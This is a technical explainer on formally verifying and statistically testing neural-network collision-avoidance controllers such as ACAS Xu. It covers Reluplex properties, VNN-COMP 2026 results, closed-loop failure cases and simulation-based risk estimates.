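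The verifier usually starts with the methods that need the least computation. It follows gradients towards a violation from many starting inputs, and if it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole region. It splits the region into pieces only if those bounds are inconclusive. One rule is to split along the input for which the slope of the bound times the width of the region is largest. If time runs out before every piece is settled, the verifier returns "unknown".

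### The ten ACAS Xu properties

*Reluplex* reports tests of its algorithm on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. In the table, distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, with positive angles to the left. COC stands for clear of conflict. The best advisory has the lowest score, and any input without a stated range can take any value.

| | Input region | Networks (previous advisory, vertical time) | Required output | Result in 2017 |
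|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,948; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | all 45 | COC score at most 1,500 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | same as 1 | 36 (any turn, all times) | COC not worst | holds on 1, false on 35 |
| 3 | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | 42 (all but COC at 60, 80 and 100 s) | COC not best | holds on 42 |
| 4 | ρ and θ as in 3; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int 700 to 800 | same 42 | COC not best | holds on 42 |
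| 5 | ρ 250 to 400; θ 0.2 to 0.4; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 400; v_int 0 to 400 | COC, 0 s | strong right best | holds |
| 6 | ρ 12,000 to 62,000; θ at least 0.7 to either side; ψ as in 5; v_own 100 to 1,200; v_int 0 to 1,200 | COC, 0 s | COC best | holds |
| 7 | whole operating range | COC, 100 s | no strong turn | timeout |
| 8 | ρ 0 to 60,760; θ −π to −0.75π; ψ −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1,200 | weak left, 100 s | weak left or COC best | false |
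| 9 | ρ 2,000 to 7,000; θ −0.4 to −0.14; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 100 to 150; v_int 0 to 150 | weak right, 5 s | strong left best | holds |
| 10 | ρ 36,000 to 60,760; θ 0.7 to π; ψ as in 9; v_own 900 to 1,200; v_int 600 to 1,200 | strong left, 20 s | COC best | holds |

The proofs were slow. Property 1 took about 110 hours in total for the 41 networks on which it finished.

A network can violate a property without being faulty. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice when the intruder is far away and slow, and it failed on 35 of 36 networks. But the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may rank every turn above "clear of conflict". *Reluplex* reports this as acceptable behaviour, so the property was too strict. The counterexample to Property 8, however, exposed a real error. The network's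 output differed from the score table at that input, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

The proofs also apply only to the exact regions in the table. Property 3 is meant to describe an intruder approaching head-on, with a relative heading of π or, equivalently, −π, but it covers only headings from 3.10 to π. An intruder with a heading of −3.12, almost exactly head-on, is outside the region, although its mirror image at 3.12 is inside.

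The algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but the 2017 program used ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error exceeded one millionth. This makes a false proof unlikely but, according to *Reluplex*, does not guarantee soundness.

### Local robustness

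Many open-loop proofs concern *local robustness*, which means that the network's decision stays the same within a small distance of one input. A network is robust at an input $x$ up to a distance $\delta$ if

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{advisory}(x') = \text{advisory}(x)$$

for every input $x'$. In other words, changing each of the five inputs by up to $\delta$ must not change the advice.

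*Reluplex* tested five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network. Around three of them, the advisory stayed the same up to a distance of 0.1, the largest tried. Around the other two, it stayed the same up to 0.025 but changed within 0.05. Larger regions took much longer to check. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

Unlike the ten properties, local robustness does not specify which advice is right. If the network wrongly gives "clear of conflict" at the central input, a robustness proof shows that it gives the same wrong advice everywhere nearby. A lack of robustness is also not always a fault, because the advice has to change somewhere. An input near the boundary between a weak and a strong left turn will have neighbours that get different advice.

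*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes a method that starts from about 2.7 million ACAS Xu inputs with known correct advisories and groups nearby inputs that share an advisory. A verifier then checks that the network gives this advisory throughout a small region around each group. The method proved that the network never gives a wrong advisory in 125 regions, and never gives a particular wrong advisory in another 52. In one of the regions, the advisory stays "clear of conflict" as long as the five scaled inputs differ from their central values by at most 0.28 in total. The analysis also found inputs where the network advises a strong right turn when it should give "clear of conflict".

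### VNN-COMP 2026

Verification has become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed in the field's yearly competition. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It tunes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, and it can split on the states of ReLUs as well as on inputs. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

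| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proven | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
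| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The size of a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every instance for the 138-million-parameter image classifier but only 62% for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. This is partly because of the properties chosen. Some properties for the large classifier let only a single pixel change, and the designers of the transformer benchmark removed the instances that a simple method could prove.

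The ACAS Xu benchmark now applies Properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six properties to one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three tools (alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all 186 instances, including Property 7 and the four cases of Property 1 that had timed out in 2017. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network on Property 1, while the leading tools now finish many ACAS Xu instances in under five seconds, though on much faster hardware. Splitting the region is still essential. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

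### Wrong answers from verifiers

A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They don't require a checkable proof when a tool claims that a property holds, so they can catch a false claim only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the right answer is already known. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

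Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties. Agate had 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and alpha-beta-CROWN 1 each. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they do not show how many tools were unsound.

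Alpha-beta-CROWN received its penalty on SoundnessBench, a benchmark containing counterexamples that ordinary searches have trouble finding. The tool answered the other 59 instances correctly. Vibecheck, built over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second overall and had no penalties.

An absence of penalties is also weak evidence of soundness. SobolBox tests a sample of inputs and then searches near the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, although its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It received full credit for 115 of them on the ACAS Xu benchmark because those properties were true. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the benchmark's designers had removed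 most instances with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT's claims may be correct, but the competition did not confirm them.

### Uses of open-loop proofs

Open-loop verification is good for finding wrong advice in situations that engineers can describe in advance. Property 8 and the unnecessary strong right turns are examples. Each counterexample that verification finds is a specific input, so engineers can compare it with the score table and use it in retraining.

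A proof also covers the inputs between test points. According to *Reluplex*, earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out errors at inputs that were not simulated. A proof of Property 6 rules out unnecessary turns at every distance, angle and speed in its region, including values between the grid points of the original table.

Open-loop proofs can also be part of a proof about a whole system. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One proof, about the brakes and the vehicle, would show that the car stops in time if the network outputs "red". Another would show that the network outputs "red" for every image in certain regions around known pictures of red lights. Together they would imply that the car stops in time for any image in those regions. Other images would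 have no guarantee, so the proposal includes a monitor that switches to a fail-safe action when an input falls outside the proven regions.

When the network is a controller, a proof about the whole system also has to cover how the plant responds to each output. Li and colleagues do this by treating the network and the equations of motion as a single function and bounding the system's state after one step.

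## Why a network that passes open-loop checks can still cause a collision

A network can pass many open-loop proofs and still fail to keep the aircraft apart. Inferring safety from these proofs requires three assumptions, all of which can fail: each output that the proofs check is right, the proofs cover the situations that matter, and a sequence of right outputs produces safe flight. Julian and Kochenderfer, who both worked on *Reluplex*, call its properties "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, also write that open-loop analyses alone cannot justify the safety of a system controlled by a neural network, because they ignore the physical feedback.

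### A small error at every step

A controller can pass a check in every possible state and still drive the system out of its safe range. Suppose that the state is a single number $x$, which must stay between −1 and 1. At each step, the plant turns the state and the controller's output $u$ into the next state

$$x' = 1.1x + u.$$

Without control, $x$ grows by 10% per step. The reference controller $u = -0.3x$ makes the next state $0.8x$, so $x$ shrinks towards zero from any starting value. An engineer trains a network to copy this controller and proves that, for every $x$, the network's output is within 0.25 of the reference controller's.

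Now suppose that the network's output is always exactly 0.25 too high. The proof is still correct, but the loop has become $x' = 0.8x + 0.25$. Starting from $x = 0$, it gives these values:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.610 | 0.738 | 0.840 | 0.922 | 0.988 | 1.040 |

The system starts in the middle of the safe range but leaves it at step 8, even though the proof had no gap in coverage. It leaves because each step keeps 80% of the previous deviation and adds another 0.25, so $x$ approaches $0.25/(1-0.8) = 1.25$.

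Errors of the same size can also be harmless. For example, a controller might be 0.25 too high when $x$ is zero or negative and 0.25 too low when $x$ is positive. If $x$ starts at zero, it goes to 0.25, −0.05, 0.21 and −0.082, and never gets further than 0.25 from zero. The engineer's check gives the same result for both controllers because it tests only the size of each error, not whether successive errors push in the same direction.

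A tolerance of 0.2 would have been strict enough, since $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$. But the 0.8 comes from the plant and the reference controller, so nobody could have worked out that tolerance from the network alone.

### A turn into the intruder's path

Bak and Tran found a similar failure in the ACAS Xu networks by searching backward from possible collisions. The two aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at 114 ft/s and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, behind the ownship and to its left, on a heading 17 degrees to the right of the ownship's. It is on course to cross far behind the ownship and then overtake it on the right.

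The system advises "clear of conflict" for the first seven steps and right turns for the remaining 55, starting with a weak right turn. The table shows some of the 62 steps, which are one second apart. The distance from the intruder's track is calculated from the published distances and angles.

| Step | Distance to intruder (ft) | Relative heading (degrees) | Ownship's distance from intruder's track (ft) | Advisory |
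|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,462 | −17.0 | 2,180 | clear of conflict |
| 8 | 54,540 | −17.0 | 2,420 | weak right |
| 19 | 43,699 | −0.5 | 2,610 | weak right |
| 35 | 27,885 | 23.5 | 2,250 | weak right |
| 51 | 11,729 | 47.5 | 1,200 | weak right |
| 55 | 7,604 | 53.5 | 840 | strong right |
| 59 | 3,418 | 65.5 | 450 | weak right |
| 62 | 253.5 | 71.5 | 130 | strong right |

The ownship moves away from the intruder's track until about step 19. Its turn then takes it back to the track just as the intruder arrives.

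A short calculation shows what would have happened without the advice. Put the ownship at the origin, facing along the x-axis, with the y-axis to its left. The intruder then starts at (−59,367, 15,910) feet and moves at (937.74, −322.42) ft/s relative to the ownship. If neither aircraft turns, their smallest separation is

$$\frac{|(-59{,}367)(-322.42) - (15{,}910)(937.74)|}{\sqrt{937.74^2 + 322.42^2}} \approx 4{,}257 \text{ feet}.$$

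They reach it after 61.8 seconds. With one check per second, the smallest recorded separation would be about 4,260 feet. The system caused a near mid-air collision between aircraft that would otherwise have passed at more than eight times the 500-foot limit.

In Bak and Tran's model of the motion, the ownship could have escaped as late as step 51, when starting a continuous strong left turn would have kept the aircraft about 540 feet apart. The system advised another weak right instead. From step 52, even a continuous strong left turn would have let the intruder pass within about 460 feet.

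The weak right at step 51 was the first advisory in this encounter that Julian and colleagues would call unsafeable, because no later turn could have prevented the collision. The 43 right turns before it were unhelpful, but the collision was still avoidable after each of them.

Bak and Tran ran the networks, not the score table the networks were trained to copy. The encounter therefore shows that the networks give dangerous advice, but not whether the error came from compressing the table or was already in it.

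### The trace and the ten properties

None of the ten properties in *Reluplex* applies to any of the 62 states. The table gives the conditions on speed, heading or network that rule out each property.

| Property | Why it does not apply |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ownship too slow (minimum 1,145 ft/s), intruder too fast (maximum 60 ft/s) |
| 3 | ownship too slow (minimum 980 ft/s) |
| 4 | ownship too slow (minimum 1,000 ft/s), intruder too fast (maximum 800 ft/s) |
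| 5 | intruder too fast (maximum 400 ft/s) |
| 6 | relative heading never between −180 and −179.7 degrees |
| 7 | only for the network with a vertical time of 100 seconds |
| 8 | ownship too slow (minimum 600 ft/s) |
| 9 | intruder too fast (maximum 150 ft/s) |
| 10 | ownship too slow (minimum 900 ft/s) |

Eight of the properties don't cover the speeds in this encounter, and both speeds are constant, so those properties could not apply to any of its states. The first state is outside the system's range, which leaves 61 runs of a network. In 54 of those runs, the previous advisory was a weak or strong right turn. Only Properties 1 to 4 apply to the two networks that handle those cases at equal altitude, and all four require an ownship speed of at least 980 ft/s. Those two networks could therefore satisfy every property on the list and still give any advisory to an ownship flying slower than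 that.

Property 6 comes closest to catching the error. It requires a "clear of conflict" advisory when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away and well away from straight ahead, and it applies to the network that advised the first right turn. But it covers only intruders flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the ownship, a range of less than a thousandth of all possible headings. If it had covered every heading, a verifier could have found a violation at step 8, when the intruder was still 54,540 feet away.

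That wider property would be wrong, though. At those distances and angles, an intruder flying in the opposite direction either passes at least 7,700 feet to the side or is already behind the ownship and moving away, but one on the same heading may be directly behind and catching up. If the ownship waits until that intruder is 12,000 feet behind, even its hardest turn gets it only about 420 feet off the intruder's track at the speeds in this encounter, so a network that obeyed the wider property would let the two collide.

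Property 7 forbids strong turns for all headings and speeds in the operating range. This makes sense when the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation, but at equal altitude it would contradict Property 5, which requires a strong right turn when a slow intruder is close and approaching from the left.

### Where the failures come from

Besides missing coverage, another cause is that the network's outputs affect its later inputs. If the ownship had flown straight, the relative heading would have stayed at −17 degrees. The advice took the relative heading through 88 degrees, so the inputs from step 9 onwards arose only because of earlier outputs. A test set drawn from uneventful flights would contain few such states.

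Researchers who train controllers to imitate an expert measure this effect directly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes a controller's error on the states the expert visits from its error along the trajectory it produces itself. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the second error can be far larger than the first, even in smooth, stable control problems. For any learning method that must return a simple, smooth controller, there are such problems where the error in operation exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

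This is a worst-case result, and errors in a stable loop often level off, as they do at 1.25 in the scalar example. It also doesn't apply directly to the ACAS Xu networks, which were trained on a table covering the whole state space rather than on recorded flights. But the 2% disagreement rate between network and table has a similar weakness, because it is an average over grid points, and the loop may spend more than 2% of its steps at points where the two disagree.

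The first right turn also changed which network ran next. The network used after a weak right advisory handled the next 47 inputs and repeated the weak right for 46 of them. The ownship may have kept turning because the networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory, a bias that also explains the violations of Property 2. Testing this would require running the "clear of conflict" network on the same states, and the published trace does not include those outputs.

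Advice that changes too often is also dangerous. In the head-on encounter with the ownship at 700 ft/s, suppose that the advice alternates every second between strong left and strong right. Each output would satisfy a requirement like that of Property 3, which rules out only "clear of conflict". But the turns mostly cancel out, so after six seconds the ownship is 110 feet off its original track, compared with about 650 feet if it had kept turning left.

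Julian and Kochenderfer found this problem in HorizontalCAS, their open-source imitation of ACAS Xu. When they allowed errors of up to 5% in the intruder's measured position, there were many regions of the state space where the system could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory. They could not rule out a series of reversals that ended in a collision.

In some states, no advice can prevent a collision because the aircraft cannot respond fast enough. Property 3 covers an intruder at most 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft closing at roughly 1,940 ft/s or more. If they are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision follows within 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the ownship less than 15 feet sideways in that time, and the next advisory comes too late. The 2017 proof that the networks never choose "clear of conflict" in this region is valid,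 but at equal altitude, satisfying the property prevents no collisions. The network would have to give good advice much earlier, in states that Property 3 does not cover.

Errors accumulate in the aircraft case as they do in the scalar one. If the ownship had followed the weak right at step 8 for one second and then flown straight, the intruder would still have passed about 4,100 feet away. That one advisory would have reduced the clearance by roughly 160 feet. A reviewer looking at it alone could reasonably call it only a needless alert.

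### Adding more open-loop properties

Engineers could add a property that forbids each failure they find. This would catch known errors, but ruling out all collisions would require properties that cover much more than past failures.

To rule out collisions, an open-loop check would have to cover every state that the loop can reach, for each combination of previous advisory and vertical time. Those states depend on the network's own advice, so engineers would need a closed-loop analysis to find them. They could avoid that analysis by covering every state from which a collision is still avoidable, whether or not the network ever leads there, but they would need the equations of motion to find those states.

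In each of these states, the list would have to contain only advisories that still allow a collision to be avoided, which again depends on the turn rates, the speeds, the pilot's delay and what the intruder may do. The entries would have to be precise, because in the encounter above a weak right was still safeable at step 50, but at step 51 only the two left turns were. The boundary between these cases shifts with both speeds, both angles and the distance.

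Every accepted advisory must also lead to another state that the listed properties cover. Otherwise, accepted advisories could lead into a region where no property applies. Proofs without a time limit, discussed later, turn this requirement into an exact condition.

Julian and colleagues wrote a list of this kind for VerticalCAS, deriving the queries from equations for the ownship's path under each advisory. The unsafeable regions depended on the ownship's climb rate, so they divided the climb rates into 100 bands of 2 ft/s and calculated the regions for each band. The verifier took 11 hours on nine parallel threads to run the queries. If it had found no violations, the result would have supported a closed-loop guarantee for aircraft that move as modelled.

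Open-loop verifiers can help prove closed-loop safety, but only if the properties they check come from an analysis of the plant. Teuber and colleagues take these properties from an existing proof that a range of control decisions is safe. In their example, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed. Under the proof, the car may brake fully at any time, but may hold its speed or choose another acceleration only under certain conditions. The verifier must show that the network always picks a permitted acceleration in every state the proof covers. Such conditions often multiply variables, but efficient open-loop verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a method that breaks the nonlinear conditions into linear queries.

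For a simple plant, the list can shrink to a single property. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, studied a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Let $c$ be the concentration in the blood when the network chooses a dose $f(c)$, and let $P$ be the highest concentration that this dose would cause on its own. The network must satisfy

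$$c + P(f(c)) \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

for every $c$ up to the safe limit $C_{\text{safe}}$. A cap on the size of each dose would not be enough, because part of the earlier doses may still be in the blood. The condition concerns one run of the network, but Sirman and colleagues needed a model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug to calculate $P$. They also needed a separate proof that meeting the condition at every dose keeps the concentration below the limit for good, provided that each dose has time to peak before the next. A network that never gives any drug would pass as well, so the condition protects patients from an overdose but not from going untreated.

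## Simulation and statistical estimates

A simulation tests the whole loop by running an encounter step by step until the aircraft have passed each other. It can include noisy sensors, slow pilots and the actual flight software, which proofs often leave out. But each run covers only one starting state and one sequence of random events. Simulation would have exposed the turn into the intruder's path described above only if someone had started a run in or very near the state that produces it.

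### Encounter models and the risk ratio

The results depend on how engineers choose the starting states. They usually draw them from an *encounter model*, a probabilistic model of how aircraft behave when they come near each other. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the models that preceded ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The simulator draws a starting state from one part of the model, which gives the probabilities of positions, altitudes and speeds and captures links between them, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. It then moves the aircraft forward using a second part, which gives the probabilities of each change from one moment to the next. For new types of aircraft there may be too little data, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

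A standard safety measure is the *risk ratio*:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and lower is better. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS, the older system on large aircraft, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do. These factors correspond to ratios of about 0.13 and 0.016.

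The ratio combines collisions that the system caused with those it failed to prevent. Suppose 1,000 of a million simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system, and 125 do with it. Those 125 may all be among the original 1,000, or 100 of them may be encounters in which the aircraft would have passed safely without the advice. The ratio is 0.125 either way. Bak and Tran raise this objection about the encounter in which the advice turned the ownship into the intruder's path. Engineers could detect such cases by simulating every encounter with and without the system and counting the new collisions separately.

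### The original simulations

Julian and colleagues tested their single large network and the score table in 1.5 million three-dimensional encounters with varied geometries and sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ for the network and 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. They attribute the network's slight advantage over the table it copies to its smooth scores, since the table lookup jumps from one grid point to the next. If all encounters counted equally, these probabilities would correspond to about 191 and 232 near mid-air collisions. If the two sets of runs were also independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time.

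That network was too slow to use, so Julian and colleagues tested the 45 small networks on another 10 million encounters. The first version had a near-collision probability of 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, which was 25% higher than the 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ of an updated table. They then removed from the training a penalty that made the scores jump, and applied it after the network had run instead. They also trained the networks to match the advisories the table gives after its final adjustments, rather than those it gives before them. The probability fell to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, too close to the table's to say which is safer. Simulation is useful here because it measures how the network's errors affect the aircraft.

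A figure of roughly 1 in 10,000 is harder to interpret on its own. Bak and Tran point out that these simulations included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, so the figure doesn't show whether a collision came from bad advice or from conditions that no advice could have handled.

The estimated probability also depends heavily on which encounters are simulated. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists results for one version of ACAS Xa, the system for large manned aircraft. With the same software, the near-collision probability was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ on one set of encounters and 1.9 × 10⁻², over 100 times higher, on another. Comparisons between systems on the same encounters are more informative. On all three sets listed, ACAS Xa's near-collision probability was 17 to 54% lower than that of TCAS.

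### 150 million uniform starts

Bak and Tran repeated the experiment under their own ideal assumptions, without noise or manoeuvring intruders. They drew the starting distance from the 2,400-foot ring just outside the system's range, and the angles and speeds uniformly from their full ranges. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, then another 100 batches with changing vertical separation and a starting vertical time between 25 and 160 seconds. The table includes rates calculated from their averages, and the last row comes from their exhaustive search backward from possible collisions.

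| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Collisions in 150 million runs | 1,707 | 7 |
| Collision rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Chance that a batch has no collisions | 4 in 100 million | 93% |
| Mean ownship speed in sampled collisions (ft/s) | 133.4 | 175.4 |
| Fastest ownship in a sampled collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
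| Fastest ownship in a collision found by search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

If collisions occur independently at an average of 0.07 per batch, the chance of seeing none in a batch is

$$e^{-0.07} \approx 0.93.$$

An engineer who ran 1.5 million of these encounters would therefore probably see no collisions, although the networks cause some. The 93% chance of seeing none is uncertain because it is based on only seven collisions, which are consistent with anything from 87 to 97%. The engineer would need about 64 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. Collisions are so rare here partly because the vertical time must reach zero during the second or so when the aircraft are close horizontally.

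The level-flight rate is about a tenth of the original estimate, but this doesn't show that the system is safer than the estimate suggested, because most of the uniformly drawn intruders would never have come close. For any given speeds and headings, the only intruders on course to pass within 500 feet are those on an arc about 1,000 feet long, on a circle about 389,000 feet around. If neither aircraft turned, about 0.26% of the encounters, or 3,850 per batch, would therefore bring them that close. The once-a-second checks would miss some of these, but the risk ratio would still be below 1%, which is an extremely good score for networks that can steer an aircraft into a collision.

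Almost all the sampled collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In the level-flight collisions, the ownship's mean speed was 133.4 ft/s and the intruder's was 997.8 ft/s. (Bak and Tran's text reverses the two aircraft, but their averages are clear.) None of the about 102 million level-flight runs with an ownship faster than 452.3 ft/s ended in a collision. The search found a level-flight collision with the ownship at 881.6 ft/s, but a tester relying on the samples could easily have concluded that faster ownships were safe.

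The comparison for intruder speeds is less reliable. Bak and Tran give 927.6 ft/s as the slowest intruder speed in a sampled level-flight collision, and compare it with a collision at 390.1 ft/s that their search found. But they also give a mean of 997.8 and a standard deviation of 147.5. Speeds between 927.6 and the 1,200 limit with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 119, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The collision at 390.1 ft/s also appears to involve changing vertical separation, not level flight.

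### Directing the search towards failures

Random sampling needs many runs when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability $p$ to within about 10% takes roughly $100/p$ runs, which is a million runs if $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and 100 billion if $p$ is 1 in a billion.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulations needed by drawing dangerous encounters more often and giving each one less weight. If the simulator draws slow ownships 100 times as often as they really occur, each collision involving a slow ownship counts as a hundredth of a collision. The estimate is still correct on average, but it can miss dangers that the testers didn't expect. If the testers had used Bak and Tran's random runs to decide what to oversample, they would have drawn even fewer fast ownships and been less likely to find the collisions involving them.

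Falsification methods look for a single failure and don't estimate how common failures are. Optimisation-based falsification gives each run a score, such as the smallest separation minus 500 feet, so that a negative score means a collision. It then changes the starting state to lower the score. The score helps because a miss by 600 feet suggests a better place to search than a miss by 20,000 feet, whereas random sampling treats both as safe runs. But the optimiser can get stuck, especially when a small change in the starting state changes the advice and makes the separation jump.

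*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for an encounter to go wrong. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS Xa during the system's development. The starting state is fixed, and a learning algorithm controls the random events that follow, such as how the pilots fly when they have no advisory. It receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

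where $R_E$ is a large bonus, $d$ is the distance at the closest approach, and $p(x \mid s)$ is how likely the event $x$ is in state $s$. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward favours the likeliest sequence of events that ends in a near collision. Without the probability term, the search could return absurd encounters, since an intruder that behaves strangely enough can hit almost anything.

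The prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the algorithm could not restore an earlier state directly. It instead chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and could return to any earlier moment by restarting the encounter and replaying the same seeds.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters in which both aircraft carried the system and the sensors were perfect. Pilots responded five seconds after their first advisory and three seconds after later ones. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 encounters. In one of them, a pilot was told to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the climb began. The pilot then started climbing from below the other aircraft, and a reversal came too late.

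The algorithm chose the random events to cause near collisions, so the 18% is not a collision rate. The other 82 encounters may not be safe. Lee and colleagues say that either no near collision was possible from those starts or the search failed to find one.

Another version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters where only one of them fails. It was used to compare ACAS X with TCAS. If the second simulation had no collision avoidance system, the method could search directly for collisions caused by the system in the first, which a risk ratio does not count separately.

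### A probability bound for every start

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* combines random motion with a proof. It applies Julian and Kochenderfer's division into cells, each with its set of possible advisories, to VerticalCAS. The method works backward in time from the collision zone, where the probability of a collision is 1, and gives every other cell $c$ the bound

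$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A(c)} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c').$$

Here $A(c)$ contains the advisories possible in the cell, $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th combination of accelerations, and $C_i$ contains the cells that the aircraft could then reach.

For example, suppose the network may advise either a climb or a descent in a cell. After a climb advisory, there are three possible accelerations with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they can lead to have bounds of 0.01, 0 and 0.2. The bound for climbing is $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.045$. If the bound for descending is 0.08, the whole cell gets 0.08, even if the network advises a descent in only one corner. The true probability can't be higher than this bound, as long as the model of the motion is right.

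In that model, the intruder accelerates up or down at $g/8$ or not at all, with equal probability. The ownship responds to each advisory one second late. When the advisory is to climb or descend, the ownship accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

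These bounds are hundreds of times higher than the 1 in 10,000 from simulation, but the two are not directly comparable. The bounds apply to the worst starting state, and only to aircraft that are already going to meet horizontally, and they include some over-approximation. In a simpler test with the intruder's climb rate fixed, increasing the number of cells from 340,000 to 12 million lowered the bound from 1.0 to 0.0268, although the networks and the motion were the same.

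The model may also underestimate the risk from pilot error. It draws the ownship's acceleration independently every second, so the chance of accelerating the wrong way for five seconds in a row is only $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. A real pilot who misreads an advisory may well keep making the same mistake for several seconds.

### Guarantees over a distribution of starts

Many statistical guarantees also treat the starting state as random. The two kinds of bound are

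$$\forall x_0 \in X_0:\ P_w(\text{collision} \mid x_0) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{x_0 \sim D,\ w}(\text{collision}) \le \varepsilon$$

where $w$ is everything random that happens after the start and $D$ is a probability distribution over starting states. The bound on the left holds for every start, so it also holds on average for any distribution of starts. The bound on the right allows some starts to lead to a collision every time, provided that $D$ rarely produces them.

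The difference is largest when nothing is random after the start, as in Bak and Tran's model. Each start then has a collision probability of either 0 or 1, so any bound below 1 that held for every start would rule out collisions. But a collision rate below 1 in 80,000 across uniformly drawn level-flight encounters is compatible with all 1,707 collisions Bak and Tran sampled.

*Conformal prediction* is a common way to get a bound over a distribution. A tester records, say, 999 trajectories and measures how far each one strays from a model's prediction. A new trajectory from the same distribution then has at least a 99% chance of straying no further than the 990th-smallest of those errors. If the predicted states, enlarged by that distance, don't touch the unsafe set, the new trajectory is safe with at least 99% probability.

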